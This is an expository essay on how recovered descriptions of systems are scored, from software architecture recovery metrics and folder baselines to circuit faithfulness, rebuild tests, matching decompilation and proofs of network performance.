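A second test merged more and more of the clusters in Hadoop's certified design, which should lower any useful score steadily. MoJoFM and the adjusted Rand index fell as expected, but a2a fell much less. Coverage stayed at 100% when the threshold was 10%. At higher thresholds it fell overall but sometimes rose along the way.

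These problems affect results on real programs too. ARC, the clustering method based on words, had the highest MoJoFM score of ten methods on the image toolkit ITK, at 76%, but its adjusted Rand index was 0. Another method, LIMBO, averaged 80% on a2a across nine programs, but its average adjusted Rand index was also 0.

MoJoFM can also overrate a design, because York University's software compares only the files that appear in both designs. Lutellier and colleagues point out that a method could score 100% by returning a design that contains only one invented file name. No serious method would do this, but one that leaves out the hardest files can gain in a similar way.

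Adding dependencies to MoJo-style measures has not clearly improved them. York University describes a version that gives more weight to moving a file if the move changes many of its dependencies from internal to external or the reverse. In experiments, this weighted distance was usually the ordinary distance multiplied by a constant.

### How accurate the methods are

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) tested six recovery methods on eight open-source programs with carefully checked designs. Two clustering methods, ARC and ACDC, routinely did better than the others, but even the best had "surprisingly low accuracy".

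Other studies have ranked the methods differently. LIMBO did about as well as the clustering algorithm ACDC in one earlier comparison but much worse in the 2013 one. Lutellier and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because they used different measures.

In their own 2017 comparison, Lutellier and colleagues used five programs and added two simple baselines. One was k-means, which grouped files with similar dependencies. The other was the program's existing folder structure, scored as though a recovery method had produced it. They argue that if a method can't beat the folders, it isn't helpful for that program.

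The table compares the folders with the clustering algorithm ACDC, which was the strongest specialised method overall. Coverage uses a threshold of 50%.

| Program | MoJoFM: ACDC (clustering) / folders | a2a: ACDC (clustering) / folders | Coverage: ACDC (clustering) / folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 57 / 57 | 80 / 64 | 27 / 14 |
| Chromium | 73 / 69 | 74 / 60 | 17 / 4 |
| ITK | 60 / 59 | 74 / 61 | 0 / 0 |
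| ArchStudio | 78 / 88 | 92 / 87 | 56 / 74 |
| Hadoop | 41 / 63 | 84 / 88 | 9 / 28 |

The folders scored clearly better than ACDC on Hadoop, and better on ArchStudio by two of the three measures. The comparison favours ACDC, because each of its scores is the best it got across several lists of file dependencies, and someone recovering an unknown design couldn't pick the list this way. On Chromium, the largest program, ACDC scored better than the folders on all three measures, but more than 80% of the certified clusters still had no majority match.

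The folders may score well because Hadoop's developers sorted their files well, or because the people who recovered the certified design followed the folders. Zhang and colleagues note that some certified designs are strongly related to folder structure. Either way, a maintainer who can already see the folders gains little from a method that scores lower.

ACDC was the only specialised method that consistently did at least as well as k-means, and LIMBO generally did worse. Whether k-means or the folders score higher can depend on the measure. On Chromium, k-means using one of the dependency lists scored 43% on MoJoFM, compared with 69% for the folders. On a2a, the same k-means design scored 77%, compared with 60% for the folders.

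The best method for a single program can also change with the input. Across five dependency lists for Bash, the method with the highest MoJoFM score changed in four cases. Bunch always had the highest a2a score, but this meant little because most methods had very similar scores.

### What a headline improvement can hide

Zhang and colleagues report that SARIF is 36.1% more accurate than the best earlier results. This figure averages its relative improvements on five measures, which range from 3% on a2a to 78% on the adjusted Rand index. The average is hard to interpret because the measures have such different scales. The increase in MoJoFM, from 47% for the best earlier methods to 61%, is easier to understand and still substantial.

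The SARIF paper compared SARIF with nine versions of earlier methods, but not with plain folders. SARIF scored 59% on Hadoop and 67% on ArchStudio by MoJoFM, below the 63% and 88% that the folders scored in the 2017 study. The two studies counted different sets of files, so their scores aren't directly comparable, which is why the baseline belongs in the same experiment. Removing folder information from SARIF's inputs lowered its average MoJoFM score from 61% to 51%.

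The number of clusters can matter as much as the method. The certified design for OODT, a data management program, has 216 clusters, but SARIF's default setting produced 28 and a MoJoFM score of 29%. Zhang and colleagues then raised the cluster-size setting 20-fold, which gave 180 clusters and a score of 56%. They already knew the certified number, so the second score shows what SARIF can do once someone has chosen the right level of detail.

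A recovered design can also score low because it reasonably differs from the reference. The published diagram of the code for a distributed camera separates the sending side from the receiving side, each with its own data processing. But 22 of the 26 data-processing files serve both sides. SARIF put them all together, which lowered its score, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this grouping makes more sense than the reference.

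None of these measures can show whether a design is good enough for a maintainer to use. Lutellier and colleagues say they would need to watch engineers work with a design that has an a2a score of 90% to learn whether it helps with maintenance.

### Asking for facts that are easier to check

Scores are easier to interpret when the reference contains facts that people can look up. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of static analysis architecture recovery tools for microservice applications*, tested tools on applications made of microservices, which are small programs that run separately and send each other requests. They found 13 free tools that could analyse the code without running it, and compared nine.

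The tools had to list an application's components, the connections between them and, in some cases, its endpoints, which are the addresses where services accept requests. Programmers mark many endpoints with standard labels in the code. One researcher searched for these labels and added 63 missing endpoints to the reference, and a second researcher checked the additions and found no errors. By contrast, Lutellier and colleagues took two years to agree with Chromium's developers on its clusters.

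Schneider and colleagues scored the tools by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{false} + \text{missed}}$$

A tool that finds 40 real connections, reports 10 that don't exist and misses 10 scores $80/100$, or 0.8. The best single tool in the study scored 0.86 overall, and a combination of four tools scored 0.91. The researchers chose the combinations using results on the same applications, so the 0.05 gain might be smaller on new ones.

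The 17 applications were also fairly small, with 5 to 17 components each, and all were written in Java. Members of the team had created the original dataset and several of the tools. Still, the results suggest that recovery tools do much better when the task is to find concrete facts. Two engineers can settle whether the checkout service sends requests to the payment service by reading the code, but they may never agree on whether the code that calculates tax is part of the checkout.

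An F1 score of 0.86 and a MoJoFM score of 41% are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much easier the microservice task is. An engineer can check a microservice tool's false connections one by one to see what went wrong. A low MoJoFM score doesn't come with a similar list of errors, because there may be several equally short ways to rearrange the files.

### Scoring a circuit by its faithfulness

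Whether a circuit reproduces a network's output sounds like a concrete fact too, but the answer depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. A common faithfulness score is

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_M$ is the whole network's probability distribution over the next token after a prompt $x$, and $p_S$ is the circuit's distribution when everything else is ablated. The score is minus the KL divergence between them, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over many prompts. A perfect circuit scores 0, and worse ones score below 0.

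Researchers can ablate the rest of the network by replacing its activations with those from another prompt (resampling), their averages (mean ablation) or zeros (zero ablation). The circuit's heads and neurons still run, but some of their inputs are now unusual. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

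They needed a separate way to decide which circuit was worse. For most tasks, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the whole network on 100 new prompts, mistakes included. They call this yardstick $Q$. For Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year, they counted how often the circuit's year was valid. A pair is misranked if circuit $B$ has the higher $Q$ but circuit $W$ has the higher faithfulness score:

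$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits for 14 tasks instead of running a discovery algorithm. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit, so every circuit for a task had the same size. Ten of the tasks came from InterpBench, and the other four used circuits that people had worked out in language models. For those four tasks, the table shows how often faithfulness misranked two edited circuits and the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, when it did.

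| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Zero ablation was no better than a coin toss for choosing between the Greater-Than circuits. On one InterpBench task, with zero ablation, 72% of the edited circuits had higher faithfulness scores than the known correct circuit despite having lower $Q$. The $Q$ of these circuits was 61 points lower on average.

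A score can also be good for identifying the right circuit but bad for comparing imperfect ones. On another InterpBench task, the known circuit never scored below a worse one, whichever ablation the researchers used. But with zero ablation, faithfulness scores misranked 18.2% of the pairs of edited circuits. This matters because researchers studying a new behaviour have only imperfect circuits to compare.

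### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. The methods were ACDC (the circuit-discovery method), edge attribution patching, its variant EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the network's links. They cut every recovered circuit to the size of the known one and compared circuits from the same method. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% (Edge-SP) and 24.4% (EAP-IG) of pairs on the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, it misranked 37.6% to 44.1%.

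Scoring the same circuits by the gap between right and wrong answers instead of by KL divergence didn't help much. With resampling, two versions of the gap had misranking rates of 16.4% and 17.6%, similar to the rate for KL divergence. All three scores were often wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the chosen circuit is better.

The researchers blame the unusual inputs, which they call context distortion. Suppose a head in the circuit copies a name to the output, and a head outside the circuit normally keeps the copying head's input at a typical size. Zeroing the outside head could make the copying fail, even though the circuit contains the copying head. Another circuit that includes less of the mechanism for handling names might be less sensitive to the change and get a better score.

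To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged, restored some of the whole network's original values on links outside them, and looked for restorations that ranked the pair correctly. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that also worked on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of links was enough.

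This is good evidence that the ablated surroundings affect the ranking. Restoring values doesn't give researchers a better score, though, because a restored value may contain information that the circuit was supposed to compute itself. The search could also try up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result would be easier to interpret if we also knew how many correctly ranked pairs a similar search could reverse.

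### Limits of the behavioural yardstick

Some of the misranking may come from $Q$ rather than from faithfulness. Suppose the whole network gives "Ann" a probability of 52% and "Bob" 48%. One circuit gives them 48% and 52%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.003 from the network but gives the wrong answer, while the second has a divergence of 0.47 and gives the right one. $Q$ ranks the second circuit higher on this prompt, but a researcher who cares about the network's uncertainty could reasonably choose the first.

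The losses with resampling were also small. For discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, the average loss was 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the method. Each test used 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, that is roughly three to six answers out of 300. A different set of prompts might well reverse some of those pairs.

The losses with zero ablation are too large to dismiss this way, but they depend on how $Q$ was calculated. Geng and colleagues had to ablate the rest of the network to calculate it, and they always used resampling, so $Q$ doesn't measure the circuit in its natural surroundings. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that scores from zero ablation don't predict how well circuits do with resampling. It doesn't show that resampling gives the correct order.

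Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can also match the network's answers without containing the mechanism the network uses. Their results best support a warning about choosing a circuit by one faithfulness score. The 13.2% to 24.4% range is not an estimate of the share of published circuits that are wrong.

### Random circuits and random networks

The folder baseline shows how well someone could do without a recovery method. For circuits, the closest equivalent is a random circuit of the same size in the same network, which the heavily edited circuits approximate. With 75% of its components swapped, the circuit for indirect object identification agreed with the network on 48% of answers, down from 99%. The Greater-Than circuit fell from nearly 100% to 54%. Guessing would get about half right on either task, so the particular components in the original circuits clearly matter.

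The published circuit for completing Python documentation is less convincing. It agreed with the whole network on only 34% of answers, though the heavily edited versions agreed on only 11%. A discovery method could find this circuit, score perfectly against the published answer, and still fail to reproduce most of the network's answers.

Researchers can also run their whole method on a network with the same layout but random weights. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed this check by fitting untrained Pythia models perfectly. Applying the check to faithfulness takes more care, because an untrained language model tends to give all tokens similar probabilities whatever the prompt, so almost any circuit can reproduce its output. It is better to compare the share of the divergence that each circuit removes than the amount that remains. Suppose that ablating everything in a trained network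 produces a KL divergence of 4.0, and keeping the circuit reduces it to 0.4. In the random network, the two numbers might be 0.02 and 0.01. The random network's circuit leaves a divergence 40 times smaller, but it removes only half of the divergence, compared with 90% for the trained network's circuit.

Software engineers could borrow this test by shuffling a program's dependencies, keeping the number per file the same, and running a clustering method on the result. If the method's MoJoFM score hardly fell, the real dependencies would explain little of its success on the original program.

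### Checklist for a reported score

| Question | For a recovered design | For a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What does a simple answer score? | Score the folders and k-means on the same files | Score random circuits of the same size |
| What does the method score when there is nothing to find? | Shuffle the dependencies | Use a network with random weights |
| Are the sizes comparable? | Compare the numbers of clusters | Compare circuits with equal numbers of the same kind of unit or link |
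| Does the ranking survive a different test? | Add the adjusted Rand index to MoJoFM or a2a | Change the type of ablation as well as the formula |
| Did anyone use the answer to choose the settings? | Check how they chose the dependency list and cluster count | Check that they fixed the threshold and ablation before using the test prompts |
| How large is the difference in practice? | Count the files in the wrong place | Count the answers that change, and repeat with new prompts |
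| What did the score leave out? | List files missing from either design | List prompts on which the circuit and network disagree |
| Would the result help with the intended task? | Have maintainers use the design | Predict the effect of a new intervention, then try it |

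## Rebuilding the system from its recovered description

Similarity scores require a reference design, which took two years to produce for Chromium. Researchers can avoid this work with a round-trip test, which requires only the original system. One person or program describes the original system, another builds a new system from that description, and researchers compare the two. If the description captures the design, the systems should be alike in whatever the description covers.

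The result also depends on the builder. A weak builder may fail with a perfect description, and a builder who already knows the system may succeed even if the description is useless. The description needs some limit on its length or form, because otherwise it could contain the original code.

### Rebuilding 29 Python libraries

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) ran this test with AI agents. For each library, an analysis tool first listed the dependencies. A language model then read this list and project files such as the README, but not the source code. It wrote separate documents on what users want from the library (the intent), its requirements, and its architecture.

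An agent then rebuilt 29 fairly small Python libraries from scratch, given either the intent alone or all three documents. In both cases, it also received 30% of the library's tests and an interface contract, which named the modules (usually single files), classes and functions that the tests use. The researchers kept the other 70% of the tests for grading. They used documents from two language models and ran each combination three times, for 340 valid runs.

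| Measure | Intent only | Intent, requirements and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Module F1, leaving out modules named in the contract | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Agreement on which classes and functions belong together | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Length of the task prompt | 1,000 tokens | 4,800 tokens |

Module F1 is the F1 score of the agent's list of modules against the original list. If the contract names 8 of a library's 12 modules, the score covers only the other 4 and any extra modules the agent creates.

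The increase in module F1 was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), but the differences in held-out tests and agreement were not. The interval for held-out tests ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8.

Behaviour and structure need to be checked separately, because an agent could put a whole library into one file and pass every test, or copy the original's module layout exactly and fail them all. In this study the extra documents brought the structure closer to the original, which test results alone would not have shown.

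The documents may still contain useful information about behaviour. The agent passed only about half of the tests it could see, and 69% of runs used up their limit of 1,000 steps, so a stronger agent might have benefited more. Both versions failed about two-thirds of the held-out tests. By the test's original standard, neither set of documents was enough for this agent to rebuild the libraries.

The contract and the visible tests gave the agent a lot of information. The contract named 67% of a typical library's modules, and for five libraries it named all of them. With every module counted, the agent scored 0.77 with the intent alone. The visible tests also show how to call some functions and what they should return. The agent may have remembered some of the libraries from its training, though that would have helped in both conditions.

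Some of the structural gain may come from names, because the agent could copy a module's name from the architecture document and create a file with that name, whatever code it put inside. The measure of which classes and functions belong together ignores module names. It didn't improve, but at 0.92 it had little room to. Sas and colleagues think the agent learned from the design the documents describe, because documents that named more modules didn't produce larger gains. They could check this by giving another agent the intent and only a list of module names.

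### Rebuilding the exact binary

Hobbyists who reconstruct old video games use a much stricter standard called matching decompilation. They write source code, usually in C or C++, that compiles to exactly the same machine instructions as the original (decomp.me, *Frequently Asked Questions*). This usually requires the original compiler and settings. Engler (2021) notes in *How Ocarina of Time was decompiled* that an exact match is harder to achieve than working code but trivial to check. It's enough to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file's contents.

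Identical binaries behave the same on every input, bugs included, but tests cover only some inputs. Code from the decompiler Decaf passed the tests for 83.9% of functions, but Shypula and colleagues report an exact match for only 70.9%. At least 13% of the functions therefore passed their tests but compiled to different instructions.

AI has made matching much faster. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists tracked such projects' progress, announced it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said that matching a moderately sized game used to take a group of contributors years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as saying that models such as GPT-6 Astra now speed up the work significantly, given guidance and code review.

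GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using Claude Code, with help from two other people, to match 51% of the code in a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. tangOS decomps, a group working on Super Mario 64 DS, has matched about 98% of the game's functions but only about 91% of its code, so the remaining functions must be much larger than average.

Some of the AI reconstructions don't meet this standard. Encounter complained about people who rush out barely working versions of a game while others are still decompiling it. Koebler also describes "clean room" clones, whose makers never look at the original code, so a clone can play like the original without sharing any of its design.

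Even an exact match doesn't recover the authors' names or reasons, because the compiler discards them. Suppose a game runs at 30 frames per second and its source contained this line:

`invincible_frames = 2 * FRAMES_PER_SECOND; // one second was too hard`

The compiler works out the multiplication in advance and produces an instruction that stores the number 60. A hobbyist who writes `timer_b = 60;` can get the same instruction. The new source doesn't show that 60 means two seconds, so someone who later converts the game to 60 frames per second may not realise that the number should become 120. The binary also doesn't record that players found one second too hard. Hobbyists sometimes find original names in leftover debugging files, but matching the binary can't confirm them.

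A match also doesn't guarantee readable code. Someone could reproduce the binary by writing the original instructions in assembly language without understanding any of them. Willison, a programmer, quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiled much of the game Snowboard Kids 2 with Claude, as saying that a good match should also look like something a developer of that period "would plausibly have written". People have to judge that, since the hash is the same either way.

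### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

Researchers have rebuilt parts of neural networks too. The image-recognition network InceptionV1 has a group of ten neurons that each respond most strongly to curves at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* describes how they behave. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from simpler ones that detect lines and edges.

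To test the explanation, the researchers built an artificial version of the curve neurons without any training. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The researchers then showed drawings of curves with many radii and orientations to both sets of neurons, and the artificial ones responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

This is good evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism, because they used their explanation to choose the artificial weights. But drawn curves test only part of what the natural neurons do. The natural neurons also have a weak preference for small lines perpendicular to the curve, and a barely visible change to a curve can shift their activations by several standard deviations. An artificial neuron could respond correctly to most curves without having either property.

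The ten neurons are also only part of how InceptionV1 represents curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found features for orientations that no known curve neuron covered. Even a perfect copy of the ten neurons would have lacked these features, and comparing it with the originals could not have revealed the omission.

### Turning small networks into Python

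Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the translation of small networks into programs. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running set of numbers called the hidden state. The steps are:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights without reducing that accuracy, for example by rounding those very close to whole numbers.
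3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find simple formulas that reproduce the network's updates and outputs, and insert them into a Python program.

For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, here the output digit and the carry digit. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the two-bit values to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

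To recover whole numbers, MIPS looks for regular spacing in the hidden values. If those values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they equal $1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2$. The program can then use 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but GPT-4 Turbo is from 2023, and current language models would probably solve many more.

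GPT-4 Turbo's successes show that a builder can often write a correct program without looking at the network. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a program uses the network's algorithm. The programs from MIPS are more convincing because their formulas come from the network's hidden states.

These networks were tiny. The search allowed a hidden state of at most 128 numbers, and the researchers dropped any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly. MIPS also needs hidden states that fall into neat clusters or grids, and a language model's hidden states are unlikely to be that orderly.

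### Proving performance from an explanation

An explanation of a network should also make it easier to prove how well the network performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. Their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

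The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, so the number 12 gets about 12 times as much attention as the number 10. It then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest usually dominates the output.

Each proof combines a calculation on the weights, $C$, with a general argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy:

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy}$$

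If the calculation gives 0.95, the network is guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The simplest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million. It requires no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. For the input (5, 9, 40, 12), the right answer is 40. The combined pull of 5 and 9 away from that answer is a weighted average of their separate pulls, so it can't be worse than the worse of the two. If the network is right on every input that contains 40, ends in 12, and has only 5s or only 9s in the remaining positions, it must also be right on (5, 9, 40, 12). The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

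Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs must assume that whatever the approximation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the worst possible replacement values.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
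|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use approximations, and the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use approximations without that fact | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but using one more fact about the network doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Length alone would be a poor score, because a very short proof can show that accuracy is at least 0%. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever its source.

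The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If 100 approximations are each off by 1 in a random direction, their total error is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the directions has to allow for 100. When the researchers separately approximated each of the three tables of weights behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

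### Later proofs and larger networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the proofs to other small networks that combine operations such as reorderings of four objects. Its explanation of the networks was more complete than earlier ones, so the proofs were shorter and gave better guarantees. For many of the networks, but not all, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

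*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains an MLP layer, which the 2024 transformers lacked. The layer approximates an integral, and its neurons act roughly like the thin slices used to estimate the area under a curve. Checking a layer with 100,000 weights on 10,000 inputs takes about a billion operations. Ideally, the length of a proof would grow with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about 110,000 here.

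People had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for several layers. The researchers mainly tested this method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the bounds within a single MLP layer were informative.

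Some of the error arises because features interact. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and one feature contributes 3 while another contributes −2. Together they make the neuron output 1. Separately, they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A proof that handles features one at a time has to allow for this difference. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made it about 20% worse at reconstructing activations.

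### Rebuilding one part of a language model

None of these tests can yet cover a whole language model. Requiring an exact match to its weights would be too strict, because networks with different weights can behave identically. MIPS and the handwritten proofs work only on tiny networks, and the automatic proofs don't yet give useful guarantees. But researchers can replace one part of a language model and see how well the rest still works.

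Sparse autoencoders and transcoders already serve as stand-ins for parts of a network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such stand-ins in five language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They calculated a guaranteed upper bound on the difference between a stand-in and the original over a range of activations around a sentence and its variants with synonyms. In GPT-2, the bound was larger in later layers. The largest differences they found were also larger there, so the pattern wasn't only due to loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder to lower the bound reduced it by about 90%.

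But these stand-ins learn by imitating the network, so a close match doesn't show that people have described the stand-ins' features correctly. To test the descriptions, the builder should work from them alone.

A version of this test is practical now. One team describes what an attention head or a small group of neurons does, and a person or AI agent who has never seen the network writes code to do the same job. The researchers then run the language model with this code in place of the original part. They can score the result with a formula that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses for reconstructed activations:

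$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the error is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with the part set to zero and 3.1 with the rebuilt part, the score is 0.8.

The builder would also need an interface: the residual stream directions that the part reads from and writes to. These could reveal much of the answer, as the contract did for the Python libraries. So a second builder should get the same interface and a one-line statement of the task, but no description. The difference between the two scores would show how much the description adds.

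The test prompts should include paraphrases, because replacing one word with a synonym often changed many of the strongest features in Ladner and Althoff's experiments. GPT-2's prediction also changed for 21% of such replacements, so some of the change in features comes from the model itself. The rebuilt part should therefore be compared with the original on the same paraphrase.

A high score for one rebuilt part wouldn't mean that the whole model could be rebuilt this way. That part would still get its inputs from original parts, and it might fail when they come from other rebuilt parts that contain errors. Researchers could check this by replacing two connected parts at once and seeing whether the model's error rises by more than the sum of the increases from replacing each part alone.

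## When several descriptions fit the system, or no short one does

Two different descriptions of a part can each produce a copy that works as well as the original, so a working copy doesn't show that its description is the only good one. Better extraction tools may not remove this problem, because some systems have several accurate descriptions and others may have no short one.

### Two good designs for one shop

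Suppose the online shop has nine files. The checkout, the catalogue and the customer accounts each have one file that draws web pages, one that applies business rules and one that stores data. One architect groups the files into components by feature (checkout, catalogue and accounts). Another groups them by technical job (pages, rules and storage). Both groupings describe real divisions in the code.

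If the feature design is the certified answer, the other design scores 0% on MoJoFM, because turning it into the feature design takes six moves, the most any design could need. That is no better than putting every file in its own component. Its adjusted Rand index is −33%, which is worse than random grouping.

Link and colleagues list subjectivity as an inherent limit of ground truth, because a person has to decide what the correct answer is. They also point out that the usual measures compare only which files are grouped together, so a method gets no credit for correctly identifying a component's purpose.

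This may partly explain why comparisons of recovery methods contradict each other. Three of the studies that Lutellier and colleagues review give circular rankings. In one, WCA beat an older method, complete linkage. In another, complete linkage generally beat the clustering algorithm ACDC, although no method was consistently best on the study's three criteria, which included stability and closeness to an expert's answer. In the third, ACDC beat WCA.

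Using the same measure in every study might not settle this, because a method that tends to find technical layers would score higher than other methods on programs whose certifiers think in layers, and lower on the rest. Researchers could check this by scoring each method against two certified designs of the same program.

### What the programmers knew

Even a design that everyone accepts leaves out much of what the original programmers knew. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is a theory of the program rather than its text. He meant an understanding that lets them explain how each part relates to the world, justify its design, and judge how best to change it.

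Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and another set out to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the source code, documents explaining the design, and personal advice from the first group, but still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simpler changes that fitted the existing structure.

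According to Naur, this happens because a good change depends on noticing that a new need resembles one the program already meets, and nobody can list every such resemblance in advance. In the shop, the authors might think of a refund as a gift card that the customer never bought, and so add refunds in a few lines. A newcomer who had read the same files might write a separate refund system. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the original theory from the text and documents alone, and that a new team may do better solving the problem again from scratch.

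Naur's argument rests on a few cases from his experience, and it is more convincing about recovering the original theory than about gaining useful understanding in general. The engineer who spent four weeks with Excel learned enough to plan how to extract its components, and that job didn't require recovering its developers' theory of the program.

A similar reply applies to the nine-file shop. An engineer replacing the database can use the design with a storage component, and one removing customer accounts can use the design with an accounts component. Neither engineer needs there to be a single correct design, and the underlying facts, such as which files use `checkout_rules.c`, are the same in both designs.

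The layered and feature designs give different answers to some questions, though. Replacing the database affects one component in the layered design and three in the feature design, so the number of components a change will touch depends partly on which view the architect chose. Recovered designs are safest to rely on for questions that have the same answer in every reasonable view.

### Adding on a clock

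Nobody held a theory, in Naur's sense, of a trained network's algorithm, but several descriptions can still fit the network. Researchers have studied this most closely for modular addition, or addition on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock.

One way to do this is by rotation. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 5 and 9 become 150 and 270 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, and taking away a full turn leaves 60, which is 2 o'clock.

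A network can do the same thing without storing any angles. It can represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give its position on a circle, and combine them with standard identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 150 and 270 degrees, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the position of 2 o'clock.

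In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a version of this method in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours. It soon memorised those sums, but learned to do the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

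The network used five circles at once. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the number before. On the other four, the steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ is the step size. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. On a single circle with a step size of 1, the next number up would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. With the network's five circles, if all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

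This formula is one of the best-supported explanations of a trained network. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five step sizes made the network do no better than guessing, while removing the other 95% of possible step sizes slightly improved its performance.

### A second way to add

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. The rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock, must multiply values from the two inputs, and a transformer can do this with its attention heads. Zhong and colleagues made the attention the same for every input, then trained the network to add hours on a 59-hour clock.

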